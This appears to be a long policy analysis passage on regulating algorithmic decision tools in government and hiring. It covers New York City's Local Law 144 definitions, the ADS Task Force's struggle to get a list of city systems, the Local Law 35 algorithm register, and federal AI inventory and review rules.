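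The New York City Council exempted tools that neither support decisions nor "materially impact" people, and its examples included junk email filters, calculators, databases and spreadsheets. Under a literal reading, a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants does not qualify for the exemption, but an employer could still point to the word "spreadsheet" in the list. The final rule added no further examples.

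A spreadsheet can also do harm. A formula that takes off points for every gap in employment could reject more women than a neural network does.

### Technique, role and effect

Lawmakers can define the systems a law covers in three main ways: by the technique the software uses, by the software's role in a decision, or by the decision's effect on people.

A technique test has the advantage that someone can examine a product once and get an answer that holds for every customer. One commenter on the rule, Mike Fetzer, wanted the city to adopt Congress's definitions of artificial intelligence and machine learning, and to drop "statistical modelling" and "data analytics" altogether. His comment is on the city's page for the rule, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. But the technique has little to do with the harm. Groves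 and colleagues note that the city's test excludes a model with intentionally discriminatory weights if a person set them by hand. (They also think it limits the law to deep learning, which seems too strong, since a regression in which software selects and weights the variables would qualify.)

A role test comes closer to what matters, because software can't do much damage if nobody uses its output. But the role depends on the employer's hiring process, which can change from one recruiter to the next and which outsiders can't see. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2021), a bill from the same year as the city's law, was an attempt to make the role easier to recognise. It covered systems that establish preferred candidates "without relying on candidate-specific assessments by individual decision-makers", and it named personality tests, cognitive ability tests and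 résumé scoring systems. A list like this gives employers more certainty, but it can go out of date.

Under an effect test, a law covers a system based on what people could lose from the decisions it helps make. Stoyanovich, who supported the city's bill, described hiring systems as ones that process data about people and help make decisions that matter to their livelihoods, whether or not they use AI. This test is the hardest to evade, but also the most likely to cover a shop owner's spreadsheet.

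The differences are easier to see when one applies all three tests to the same software, with the city's rule standing in for technique and role:

| System | Technique | Role | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that alone decides who gets an interview | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network score worth 40%, beside an interview worth 60% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spreadsheet formula with hand-set weights that alone rejects 400 of 500 applicants | No | Yes | Yes |
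| Personality test with a fixed scoring key, worth 40% beside an interview worth 60% | No | No | Yes |
| Junk email filter that learns from examples | Yes | No | No |

Local Law 144 requires an audit only if a system meets every test, so only the system in the top row needs one. Each test excludes systems that another would include, so a law with broad language ends up covering few systems.

### The case for a narrow law

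The simplest argument for a narrow law is that a broad one is too burdensome. NYU Langone Health told the department that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year and couldn't process them without data analytics. It wanted an exemption for health care, because waiting ten business days after notifying candidates would leave nursing jobs empty for longer. Hospitals do have urgent vacancies, but they could largely avoid the delay, because the department's guidance lets an employer post one general notice on its careers page and, ten business days later, start using the tool for any job, whenever it advertises that job. Objections about burden therefore need checking against what the law requires.

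Another argument for the three cases is that they give employers' lawyers something specific to apply, whereas "substantially assist" alone would leave employers guessing. But the weighting test, though precise, measures the wrong thing, because its result depends on how an employer divides up its other criteria.

A narrow law can also help a small agency concentrate on the tools that matter most, but only if the agency can tell which tools those are. If the law exempts tools based on their role in hiring decisions, an inspector has to find out how recruiters use the score, which takes longer than checking whether the employer has the software. Stoyanovich rejected the staffing argument altogether. She compared hiring software with food and medicine, which nobody would want sold untested because the city was short of money, and offered academic help with the work.

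The best argument for limiting the protected groups is that vendors may lack data on some of them. Raghavan (2020), in *Testimony of Manish Raghavan before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, explained that an auditor can't measure how a tool treats gay or disabled applicants if the vendor doesn't know who they are, and that applicants may reasonably prefer not to say. An audit that promised to cover every kind of discrimination would give false assurance. This argument applies only to comparing groups' results, though. The 12 groups asked for accessibility testing, which can show that a blind applicant can't complete a timed test even if nobody knows how many applicants are blind. The 2021 state bill limited its statistical report to sex, race and ethnicity, but also required vendors to explain how disabled candidates could get accommodations.

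Many of these disagreements arise because Local Law 144 has a single definition, and every system that meets it needs an expensive audit. A city could instead require employers to declare any software that scores, ranks or rejects applicants, and require audits for a narrower group of systems. Employers who thought a system was exempt from an audit would give a reason. The shop owner would fill in a short form, or be exempt because the business is small. Inspectors would then have specific claims to check. New York hasn't tried this with private employers, and someone would have to read the forms, but the department already advises employers to keep most of the information they would declare.

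### Attempts to widen the scope

State legislators have tried to replace the role test. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes in NYC's AI Bias Audit* (2024) describes two bills pending in March 2024, S7623 in the state Senate and A9315 in the Assembly. They would require an audit whenever AI helps people make an employment decision, even if those people give other factors more weight. They would also let applicants and workers sue both the employer and the developer, restoring some of the vendor responsibility that the city council had removed. The firm, which advises employers, called the city's test a "loophole" and said that companies could properly consider themselves outside the law if human managers played the predominant role. It saw the same risk in a California proposal that would apply only when AI was a "controlling factor".

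The city's definition appears to be unchanged. Some commercial websites refer to a 2026 amendment of the rule, but on 27 July 2026 the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page still listed the 2023 version as adopted, with no amendment. This is good evidence against the reported amendment but doesn't rule it out, because a separate new rule might not appear on that page.

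## Obtaining information from the agencies and companies that hold it

An oversight body can make little use of a definition if it can't find out which systems exist, and the people who know may prefer not to tell it. New York's Automated Decision Systems Task Force had 18 months to advise the city on its algorithms but finished without getting a list of them.

### From source code to a task force

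James Vacca, who chaired the council's technology committee, introduced the original bill in August 2017, partly because he couldn't answer constituents' questions about the results of agencies' software. The bill covered algorithms that agencies used to target services, impose penalties or guide policing. Richardson, who edited the shadow report (an unofficial account of the task force by advocates and researchers), describes how the bill was narrowed. The original version would have required agencies to publish their source code and let the public inspect and test the systems. City officials told an October hearing that this might not be feasible, could expose the city's computers to attack, and would help people game the systems.

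One draft from that autumn would have required much less. The mayor would have had to publish a list of every automated decision system (ADS) in use, with its purpose and the decisions it helped make. For technical details, the city could either publish a plan for releasing them or explain in detail why it could not. The draft also would have created a task force. By 7 December the council had removed every disclosure requirement and kept only the task force, and four days later it passed the bill 47–0.

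Losing the list probably hurt the task force more than losing the source code, because it needed the list to start work. Local Law 49 gave the members no power to demand records. It also exempted disclosures that would break other laws, interfere with police work, endanger public health or safety, or reveal proprietary information.

### Eighteen months without a list

Nine of the mayor's 20 appointees worked for city agencies, including all three chairs. The rest included computer scientists, civil rights lawyers, the head of a technology industry group and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute. In January 2018 a coalition of advocates had asked the mayor to leave out agencies that faced lawsuits or public criticism over their algorithms. It named the medical examiner, the police and the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice, but the last two still got seats.

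The New York City Automated Decision Systems (ADS) Task Force held over a dozen formal meetings and several dozen working sessions, and spent much of its first year deciding what counted as an ADS. Officials objected that the law's broad definition would cover calculators and Excel files, and proposed a narrower focus on algorithms and advanced machine learning. In a passage quoted in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, Whittaker wrote that she and other outside members had argued for a broad definition based on a system's purpose and context. Under that definition, a spreadsheet could qualify if an agency used it for something important. The members never agreed on a definition. In May 2019 the chairs announced a checklist for identifying an ADS, and members disagreed about it at a public forum.

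An argument like this is hard to settle without real examples. The members could have gone through 30 systems and asked which deserved scrutiny, but the city hadn't shown them any.

*New York City's AI task force stalls* (2019) reported that the task force still had no agreed definition when the council's technology committee held a hearing on 4 April 2019. One of the task force's chairs, Jeff Thamkittikasem, who also directed the Mayor's Office of Operations, testified that it was "not going to produce a list of algorithms in use by the city". The chairs conceded that the members hadn't reviewed any city systems.

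Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019), two appointed members of the task force, gave their own joint statement at the hearing, *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*. According to Richardson, task force members told the council that the city was reluctant to share information, that they needed it to fulfil their mandate, and that the council should help them get it. Haven and Selbst (2019), in *Open Algorithms Law*, made a similar request on behalf of the research institute Data & Society.

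A week later the AI Now Institute published its own chart of systems in use, compiled from press reports and public documents. Peter Koo, who now chaired the technology committee, sent Thamkittikasem 13 sets of questions, which appear in the AI Now Institute's *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019). In one, he asked whether the city would provide a list even though the law did not expressly require it.

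The city never did, but its lawyers approved a review procedure, and members eventually examined four examples, one each from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. The final report names the departments without describing the systems.

### The official report and its critics

The task force published its report on 19 November 2019. It recommended a central office that would guide agencies, decide which systems deserved most attention, and collect information about those systems to publish where the law allowed. Some members wanted the office to have enforcement powers, and some wanted agencies to report detailed facts about each system. The report included neither proposal because other members disagreed and it contained only what everybody could accept. A city spokesperson told MuckRock that the report reflected "an overwhelming consensus". One critic told WNYC that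 the city could have produced it without a task force (*New York City Created A Task Force To Study How It Uses*, 2019).

School admissions show how missing information weakened the task force's recommendations. The AI Now Institute had told the task force that students could appeal a high school match only on fixed grounds such as medical hardship, and not because the system had made a mistake. That spring, an error had sent 144 students false rejections from a sought-after school. Anyone who knew these facts could have recommended making system errors a ground for appeal. The task force instead advised agencies to make sure their existing complaint channels could handle questions about an ADS.

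The shadow report came out on 4 December. Its contributors wrote it in anticipation of the official report, so it doesn't respond to that report point by point. Its proposals are far more specific than the official report's. It lists the documents vendors should hand over and would give agencies 20 days to explain a decision to anyone who asks. According to PoliticsNY's *“Shadow Report” Clashes With City Algorithms Report* (2019), it also renews the demand for source code, which the official report does not. Many contributors had campaigned on the issue and were hardly neutral, but much of their chronology rests on letters and transcripts that others can check.

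Albert Fox Cahn, who founded a New York privacy group, gives the harshest account in Fast Company's *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*. He attended meetings in place of his then employer, who was a member. He says the city first proposed only half a dozen meetings, then responded to requests for data with delays and, by the spring of 2019, "outright denials". He also says the city had model cards (descriptions of a system's purpose, performance and data) for dozens of systems but withheld them from the members.

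A city spokesman said in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* that Cahn had attended only three times and had misrepresented the process. Cahn did stop attending in January 2019, so he knew about the spring refusals only through members he stayed in touch with. But the chair's testimony supports his account of the list. His claim about the model cards has no such support, and it matters a good deal because if the cards existed, officials were withholding documents they already had, and if not, some agencies may have had little to hand over.

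### The city's reasons for refusing

Officials gave four main reasons for withholding information: privacy, security, vendors' confidentiality and the breadth of the definition. These reasons are much stronger against publishing source code, an idea the council had already dropped, than against giving the members the information they wanted.

| Reason | Against publishing all source code | Against showing members a list and some examples |
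|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Weak, because personal records are usually in the data and not the code | Weak for a list; stronger for examples that include case files |
| Security | Strong for some systems | Strong only for a few sensitive tools |
| Vendor confidentiality | Strong for bought software | Weak for a tool's name and purpose; stronger for its design |
| Breadth of the definition | Strong, because the duty would cover every system | Weak, because a list can begin with the obvious cases |

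A list of systems doesn't have to contain anyone's personal information. Examples might contain some, but Koo asked why the city couldn't remove identifying details, as its data analytics office already did for other purposes.

Security is a more serious concern, especially for the police, since a suspect might learn something from the name of a surveillance tool. But this is a reason not to publish the information, and the members could have seen it in private. Local Law 49 allowed the mayor or the chair to limit who attended meetings that dealt with sensitive or proprietary information, so the council evidently expected some members to see it.

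The same provision weakens the argument for vendor confidentiality. A company may have good reason to hide how its product works, but it can seldom claim that the product's existence is a trade secret.

The official report illustrates the problem with the definition by describing an employee who adds up figures in a spreadsheet, which might count as an ADS on a literal reading. The example leaves out Local Law 49's separate definition of an *agency* ADS, which also had to help make decisions about rules, policies or actions that affect the public. Many spreadsheets would still meet that definition, and a complete inventory would have taken a long time. But school matching and predictive policing clearly belonged on the list, whether or not spreadsheets did. The coalition had also suggested, in August 2018, that agencies publish the categories they left out, such as short-lived Excel formulas,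 and explain why.

A better argument for the city is that the law asked the task force for recommendations and did not order anyone to compile a list. Richardson replies that no official said at the time that a list was outside the task force's remit. That is a fair complaint about good faith, but the council had removed the duty and had little reason to be surprised when the administration read the law literally.

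### Four causes of refusal and their remedies

Officials may refuse a request for reasons other than the ones they give. An agency may withhold information because nobody can compel it to answer, because it agreed to secrecy in a contract, because it doesn't know which systems it uses, or because its officials prefer not to disclose it. These causes look much the same from outside, but each needs a different remedy.

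A body that lacks legal power needs a subpoena, a court-enforceable order to produce records. The task force could only ask for records. Greyerbiehl found no guarantee that the task force's successor, the algorithms management and policy officer, would get a complete list either. A subpoena works best for someone who already knows which record to demand, and it can't obtain a document that the agency never had.

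That limit matters when a vendor holds the information, and the remedy is the purchase contract. In its August 2018 letter, the coalition proposed that every contract require the vendor to supply information about its datasets, a plain explanation of how the system reaches its results, its design documents and any tests for bias. Richardson told Nextgov that New York should use its purchasing power and stop buying from companies that refuse. This seems realistic for a city with a large budget, though a small town would have less leverage.

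New contract terms don't change existing contracts. For those, the coalition wanted agencies to publish the vendor's name, the contract, its expiry date and the reason it blocked disclosure, so that outsiders would at least know when the city could renegotiate. Contracts can also be hard to find. In testimony on the city's MyCity website, the AI Now Institute (2024) pointed to a master service agreement with Microsoft that was not in the public record. A legislature can also override secrecy, as Idaho did in 2019 when it barred vendors of pretrial risk assessments from claiming trade secrets.

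Some agencies don't know enough about their own software to answer questions about it. The AI Now Institute complained that agencies had responded to records requests by claiming not to understand the technology they used. This may sometimes be an excuse, but it plainly wasn't in a case Cahn described to the task force. Arkansas had used an algorithm to cut disabled and elderly people's care, and lost in court because it couldn't defend a system it didn't understand. The remedy is an inventory that agencies routinely update. A week after the task force finished, Koo introduced a bill to require yearly reports, and the council later enacted such a requirement as Local Law 35.

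Officials may also have an interest in staying silent, because a list gives journalists and lawyers somewhere to start. Two weeks after Vacca introduced his bill, ProPublica and the *New York Times* revealed that the medical examiner's office had built and used a faulty program to analyse DNA in thousands of criminal cases. The remedy is independence from the mayor, who chose the task force's members and chairs. His staff supported it, and his Office of Operations was responsible for drafting its report. Cahn and O'Sullivan (2019) told the council in *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq* that city staff often gave members finished plans to approve. For much of the first year, an outside foundation also drafted policy text, until members complained. But an independent body also needs the legal power to demand information, because its requests may otherwise go unanswered.

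These causes can sometimes be told apart. Vendor secrecy can't explain silence about a program the city wrote itself, nor can ignorance explain an agency's refusal to show records it has on file. In New York, the lack of legal power is certain because it is in the text of the law. The officials' motives are harder to prove. Cahn's explanation is plausible, but cautious lawyers with no duty to disclose might have behaved in much the same way.

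### The public-records route

The official report noted that residents could already request records under the state's Freedom of Information Law. Early in 2021, the journalist Todd Feathers used the law to ask the mayor's office for the briefing materials that 12 city agencies had given the task force, including any lists of systems. The correspondence is public (Feathers, 2021, *NYC ADS Task Force briefing documents*).

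| Step | Date or result |
|---|---|
| Request filed | Early 2021, with a response due on 14 April |
| First date promised by the city | 15 October 2021 |
| Extensions | 17 |
| Last date promised | 8 May 2024 |
| Records released in the published file | None |

The city attributed each extension to the number of requests the office had received. It never formally refused, and it never cited privacy, security or trade secrets. An outright refusal would at least have given Feathers reasons to challenge.

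This is only one request, and a determined applicant can do better. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, asked the police for records on predictive policing, appealed when they refused, and then sued. A little over a year later, a court ordered the police to release many of the records, but some took almost another year to arrive. The centre told the task force that it still didn't fully understand the system. A law institute can pursue records for this long, but most people affected by an algorithm can't, and neither could a task force that had to report within 18 months.

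### What a usable access clause contains

The law that creates an oversight body should therefore give that body its own right of access. Above all, the law should list the specific records covered, because a right to "relevant information" is likely to start another argument about definitions. The coalition's letter offers a good starting list: each system's name and purpose, the decisions it affects, the contract, descriptions of the data, test results, and the instructions given to staff. The law could also name a few systems, such as school matching and predictive policing, so that work on those could begin while members were still debating whether spreadsheets count.

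The clause also needs a deadline that an agency can't keep extending. The coalition proposed 20 days for explaining decisions to individuals, which might also be long enough for providing records that an agency already holds. An agency could have one extension if it gave a reason in writing, after which silence would count as refusal. Under that rule, Feathers would have had a refusal to appeal in 2021.

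Agencies that refuse to disclose information have to face a consequence. The coalition suggested making some of an agency's funding depend on disclosure. A law could also stop the agency from renewing or expanding the contract until it complied. Ordering it to switch the system off would put more pressure on officials, but could hurt the people who rely on the service. A city, for example, can't easily stop assigning children to schools. Whatever the penalty, a named official should have to explain why the agency withheld each record, and a court should be able to overrule the refusal.

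An oversight body needs a confidential way to review trade secrets and sensitive police records. Its members would sign a confidentiality agreement and read the full documents, and the public would get redacted versions. The vendor could propose redactions, but the oversight body would decide. The task force's four case reviews suggest that city lawyers can work out such a procedure when they have to. Auditors of private hiring tools, who also have trouble getting data from vendors, could use a similar arrangement.

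The law must also specify who can use the clause. If only the chair can, and the mayor appoints the chair, the other powers may never be used. A small group of members, perhaps three, should be able to demand a record on their own. Under that rule, the outside experts on New York's task force could have demanded the school-matching files in 2018 without the agreement of a chair appointed by the mayor.

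## Making agencies list their systems and seek review before use

New York's task force never got its list of city algorithms, but the city now publishes one every March. Local Law 35 makes each agency report the algorithmic tools it used, and the 2026 edition of this algorithm register (a published list of the systems that public bodies use) has 86 entries. A register is about the mildest mandate a legislature can pass, since an agency can keep using any tool it lists. An official still has to notice that the agency has a tool, decide that the law covers it and write it down. If any of those steps fails, people outside the agency probably won't find out.

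### How a tool gets onto New York's list

NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) reduces the legal definition to three conditions, and a tool has to meet all of them:

- it uses machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics or a similar method of data analysis
- it makes or helps make decisions about policies and how to carry them out
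- those decisions materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests, including access to city services

The law leaves out calculators, spreadsheets and tools that relate only to internal management, such as ordering office supplies. It also bars disclosures that would break another law, endanger the public or interfere with an active investigation. The full wording appears in New York City Council's *Int. No. 199*, a later bill to amend the law.

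The last condition takes the most judgement. Suppose an agency uses software to decide the order in which its inspectors visit buildings. Managers may think of this as internal scheduling, but a tenant without heating waits longer if the software ranks her building last.

Agencies make these decisions themselves. The technology office briefs them over several months before the December deadline, then compiles their entries for the March report. In October 2024, council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked Alex Foard, who was testifying for the office, how it made sure that agencies disclosed everything. Foard replied that the office offers guidance and sometimes discusses submissions with agencies, but that each agency certifies its own compliance and "we accept that certification" (transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*). According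 to the website's summary, the office has no mechanism to verify all submissions independently. Foard didn't say this himself, but he described no check that would find a tool an agency had left out.

Gutiérrez had in mind software that the State Comptroller had found the Department of Buildings using to look for defects in façades. The department had reported no tools for 2023. Foard couldn't discuss the details and offered to return to the matter. The report for 2025 again lists zero tools for the department. It may have stopped using the software or decided that it fails one of the three conditions, but the report gives only the number.

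### A record count

| Year of use | Tools reported | Agencies reporting at least one | Tools per reporting agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 | 3.3 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 | 4.2 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 | 4.5 |

A record 58 agencies took part for 2025, and 39 of them reported no tools. Four of the other 19 (the health department, the Mayor's Office, the technology office and the public schools) supplied 44 of the 86 entries.

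Wider participation may explain some of the growth since 2022. According to testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *local law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024), the office had worked with 45 agencies in the previous cycle and had just invited 24 more offices to join. But only two offices were new to reporting for 2025, and they contributed two tools to a total that rose by 31. The rest of the increase must have come from existing participants adopting more tools or reporting more of the ones they had.

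They may also have become less strict about what counts. Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) reports that the Department of Environmental Protection listed a free version of Google's Gemini because it had generated an image for an app's icon, and that the youth department listed software that finds shareable moments in its podcast. An icon seems unlikely to materially affect anybody's rights or benefits, so a cautious official probably reported more than the law requires. That does no harm in itself, but it means the total can rise without the public learning about more of the tools that matter.

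The city could also announce a record number of listed tools while its register became less complete, because the count excludes tools that agencies didn't list. If agencies had 80 reportable tools in 2024 and listed 55, the register was 69% complete. If they had 160 in 2025 and listed 86, it was 54% complete.

A researcher could estimate the real total with a method biologists use to count fish. Without looking at the register, she would search contracts, budgets and news reports for tools that meet the three conditions. Suppose she finds 40, and 24 of them are among the 86 on the city's register. That suggests the register covers about 60% of tools, so the real total would be around 86 ÷ 0.6, or 143. The estimate assumes that tools she can find are no more likely to be on the register than tools she can't. But an agency that keeps a tool out of the news may well keep it off the register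 too, so the true total would probably be higher.

### What an entry reveals

The longer entries are informative. For example, the Administration for Children's Services describes a model that ranks open child protection investigations by the risk of severe harm. The agency has about 50,000 investigations a year and can give about 3,000 of them an extra quality review, so it picks those with the highest scores. According to the entry, neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores, and the model is used only to choose which cases get the review.

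The agency trained this model on 815,284 past observations and tested it on another 205,241, but the entry doesn't give the test results. It describes the inputs only as administrative data about a family's past and current involvement with child welfare, and doesn't mention neighbourhood or family size, the inputs that critics of the agency's modelling have objected to. The agency may have dropped those inputs when it retrained the model, or the description may be too general to show them.

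Other entries are much less detailed. The health department's HELIX tool lets staff ask one of OpenAI's models "general questions," and Route Fifty found little in the entry about what those questions are.

The form has improved, though. In the summer of 2025 the technology office held four public sessions in Queens libraries, each with 10 to 30 people. Afterwards it asked agencies for more detail on data and vendors, and added questions about how autonomous each tool is and how often staff use it. It made these changes under the existing law, so it could presumably ask for test results too.

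### The State Comptroller's follow-up

The State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, had first audited the city's AI governance in 2023. That audit covered January 2019 to November 2022 and a sample of agencies, including those responsible for child services, police, education and buildings. It found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" and made three recommendations, which Smart Cities Dive summarises as adopting a unified AI framework, identifying policy gaps, and introducing policies to close them.

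In a follow-up on 27 August 2026, DiNapoli's office rated all three "partially implemented". (The follow-up is separate from the comptroller's audit of how the city enforces its hiring law.) The city had developed definitions, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun work on risk assessments. It hadn't finished rules for approving tools, procedures for data quality, monitoring for accuracy and bias, or a definition of acceptable use. As City & State reported, the city carried out risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis", so an agency with a risky tool could decline one.

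The technology office's spokesperson, Ray Legendre, replied that the city was reviewing the recommendations, and pointed to the record number of tools in the March report. That is real progress, but it doesn't answer the comptroller's complaint that the inventory is still incomplete. Earlier, in November 2025, a spokesperson for the office said it had "addressed" 35 of the 37 goals in the city's 2023 AI plan, though City & State couldn't establish which ones it had finished. NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025), dated 16 October, promised new or updated policy documents "imminently", but as of April 2026 the comptroller's office was still describing unfinished rules.

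### The office that is supposed to check

The GUARD Act's Office of Algorithmic Accountability could fill many of these gaps, because the law empowers it to assess tools before agencies use them and to take corrective action. When Gutiérrez introduced the main bill in February 2024, the office was called the "office of algorithmic data integrity" and would mostly have collaborated with agencies, analysing whatever data and tools they provided. The summary of the final bill on intro.nyc adds corrective action.

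The technology office opposed the idea in 2024. Foard testified that the bill might unintentionally dismantle the city's own risk assessment work and the staffing it had arranged for Local Law 35 (citymeetings.nyc, *feedback on introduction 199 office of algorithmic data integrity*, 2024). He also thought the new body would take over some duties of the Commission on Human Rights. The concern about overlap is reasonable, since a person with a discrimination complaint needs to know where to send it. The concern about risk assessment looks weaker now, because the comptroller found that process still in development a year and a half later.

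Critics from the other side thought the package was too vague. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, told the council in October 2025 that the bills didn't specify what the standards should be or how to audit a tool. John Paul Farmer, a former chief technology officer of the city, was more interested in whether City Hall would give the office real authority and whether its reviews would be quick enough for agencies to accept.

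Neither question has an answer yet. The office missed its June 2026 deadline, and City & State reported that City Hall had announced nothing further by the end of August.

If the office does open, timing will be a problem, because Local Law 35 has agencies report tools only after they have used them. A tool that an agency first used in January 2025 appeared on the public list in March 2026, some 14 months later. A reviewer who relied on that list could not assess any tool before use. The bill as introduced would also have made agencies report tools they planned to use in the following year, but the summary of the final bill doesn't mention such a duty.

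One of the companion bills requires the office to publish a list of the systems it has assessed before deployment, according to the New York City Council. Anyone could compare that list with the yearly register, and a new tool that appeared only on the register would have gone into use without a review.

### Registers elsewhere

New York State's first inventory is much weaker. It lists only 19 programs from 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies, according to *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026). The state's technology office published the inventory on 30 December 2025 and warned that it had not independently validated the entries.

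Zou compared the inventory with what the agencies had disclosed elsewhere. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two AI tools, but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. Contract records showed that the state police and the homeland security department both used Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service, but only homeland security listed it. At least seven county social services departments had chatbots that were also missing from the inventory. Dru Rai, the head of the state's technology office, told legislators that the list was probably "smaller than it should be", and guessed that agencies had held some tools back over safety or privacy. The law allows agencies to do that, and nobody has published how many tools they held back.

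California reported that none of its state agencies had used AI in a high-risk way in the past year, despite public controversies over several programs. This more likely reflects how officials interpreted "high-risk" than what their software does.

Researchers disagree about the value of the best-known city registers, Amsterdam's and Helsinki's. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) cites Floridi on their promise, and Cath and Jansen, who question whether a register works as a form of governance at all. The Netherlands also has a national register, and the UK government has a common template for register entries, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. A common template makes entries from different bodies easier to compare, but bodies can still fail to fill it in. As with New York's count, the number of entries in any of these registers doesn't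 show how complete the register is unless somebody knows how many systems exist.

### Measuring the gap in Washington

Lawrence and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure whether agencies carried out such mandates, although their figures are now four years old. They divided three US federal laws on AI into 45 requirements, mostly instructions that some official "shall" do something. The laws were a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. In October and November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence that each requirement had been met, giving the agency the benefit of the doubt where a requirement was ambiguous.

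| Mandate | Implemented | Not implemented | Could not be verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| 2020 order on trustworthy AI | 13% | 13% | 75% |
| AI in Government Act | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| All 45 requirements | 27% | 16% | 58% |

(The paper's own summary table has the "implemented" and "not implemented" headings the wrong way round, as its text makes clear. The text also gives the number implemented as 11, but the percentages only work with 12.)

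More than half of the requirements, 26 in all, fall in the last column. This limits what we can conclude, because agencies may have met some of them without publishing anything. The missed deadlines are stronger evidence. Agencies had met none of the AI in Government Act's four requirements with deadlines, which included guidance on buying AI and a new job category for AI specialists.

The trustworthy AI order also required agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI. Lawrence and colleagues looked for each inventory at the web address the government had specified, through a general web search, on the agency's own site and in the government's central AI library. Of 220 agencies that the order might cover, 168 (76%) had no inventory. But a small agency might have no AI to report, and the order didn't require it to say so. The researchers therefore looked separately at 49 agencies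 that were already using or trying out machine learning, according to an earlier survey of 142 major agencies. Of these 49, 23 (47%) had no inventory.

Using an independent source to identify agencies that had something to list is a good way around null compliance, the problem that a missing document may mean either that an agency violated the requirement or that it had no duty to produce one. The 76% figure combines both cases. The 47% figure mostly avoids the problem because it covers agencies that the independent source shows had tools, though some of those tools may have been exempt or out of use by 2022.

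The inventories that did exist were incomplete. Customs and Border Protection has a public website about the facial recognition it uses on travellers, but the system wasn't in its department's inventory. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from three of its offices, while a different office had advertised more than 60 AI projects. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reported no uses, although the earlier survey had found some. Agencies also had to publish plans for regulating AI, but only five of 41 did, and the Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section.

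### Why agencies leave things out

Lawrence and colleagues mostly blame a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions. The order didn't make clear which bodies counted as agencies or whether a department should report for its sub-agencies. They don't rule out other causes. For example, the trustworthy AI order came from a president with weeks left in office, so some officials may have expected it to lapse.

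An inventory also depends on the records that staff keep, which can be unreliable. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, recruited online from 21 countries. In 87% of their organisations, software recorded information about the system automatically. Half of respondents thought record-keeping had changed their organisation for the better, but 23% had seen employees resist it or try to evade it, and 16% had found problems in the records, such as missing details. One respondent described colleagues who changed data in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit.

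The respondents came from many sectors, including commerce and finance, and most had no more than five years' experience, so the percentages may not apply to city agencies. Some of the resistance was also innocent, coming from employees who weren't comfortable with the technology. But a certified list depends on the records behind it, so an official acting in good faith can still certify a list that leaves out systems someone else didn't report.

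### From federal lists to federal review

Congress has since required these inventories by statute, and the federal government now has a better reputation for this than the states. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told Zou that federal agencies have clearer criteria because they must determine whether a tool could harm people's rights, privacy, health or safety. She also said that they review each tool in several stages.

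Those stages come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how agencies operate. A system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review it, and a named person must sign to accept the risk.

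The current rules date from 2025, when the Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memo. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the two memos. Both require assessment, testing and independent review, so the basic structure survived a change of president. But the new memo drops the right to opt out, and it encourages agencies to consult the public instead of requiring them to notify it. Pilot projects are exempt from the full requirements if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer approves and tracks them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would be an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's work.

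Waivers are sensible in an emergency, and agencies have to report them to OMB, but the person who decides whether to grant one works for the agency that wants to use the system. Langevin, who praises the federal inventories, looked at four agencies' compliance plans. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration didn't disclose whether they had granted any waivers. The Department of Labor expected to grant none. A small agency that supervises offenders in Washington also expected to grant none, but was still working out how it would issue one.

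### Police technology and the cost of asking first

New York City's POST Act of 2020 applies a lighter kind of advance review to the police. The department must publish a draft policy for a new surveillance technology and take public comments before using it, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The city's commissioner of investigation then audits how well the department follows its policies.

The police can still object that publishing a product's name would help criminals. A sensible amendment from the New York City Council lets them withhold a manufacturer's or product's name only if they publish an explanation, specific to that technology, of why disclosure would endanger people or interfere with an investigation. They can't withhold the name from the commissioner of investigation, an official outside the department, who may state publicly that the police were wrong to keep it secret.

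Seattle, Oakland and San Diego require a department that wants to use a surveillance technology to publish a report on its likely effects and get the elected council's approval first. Departments also need approval for technology they already use. This gives the council a veto, which no register does, but it also creates a queue of technologies awaiting approval. San Diego's council has since given departments more time to get existing technology approved and narrowed what its ordinance covers.

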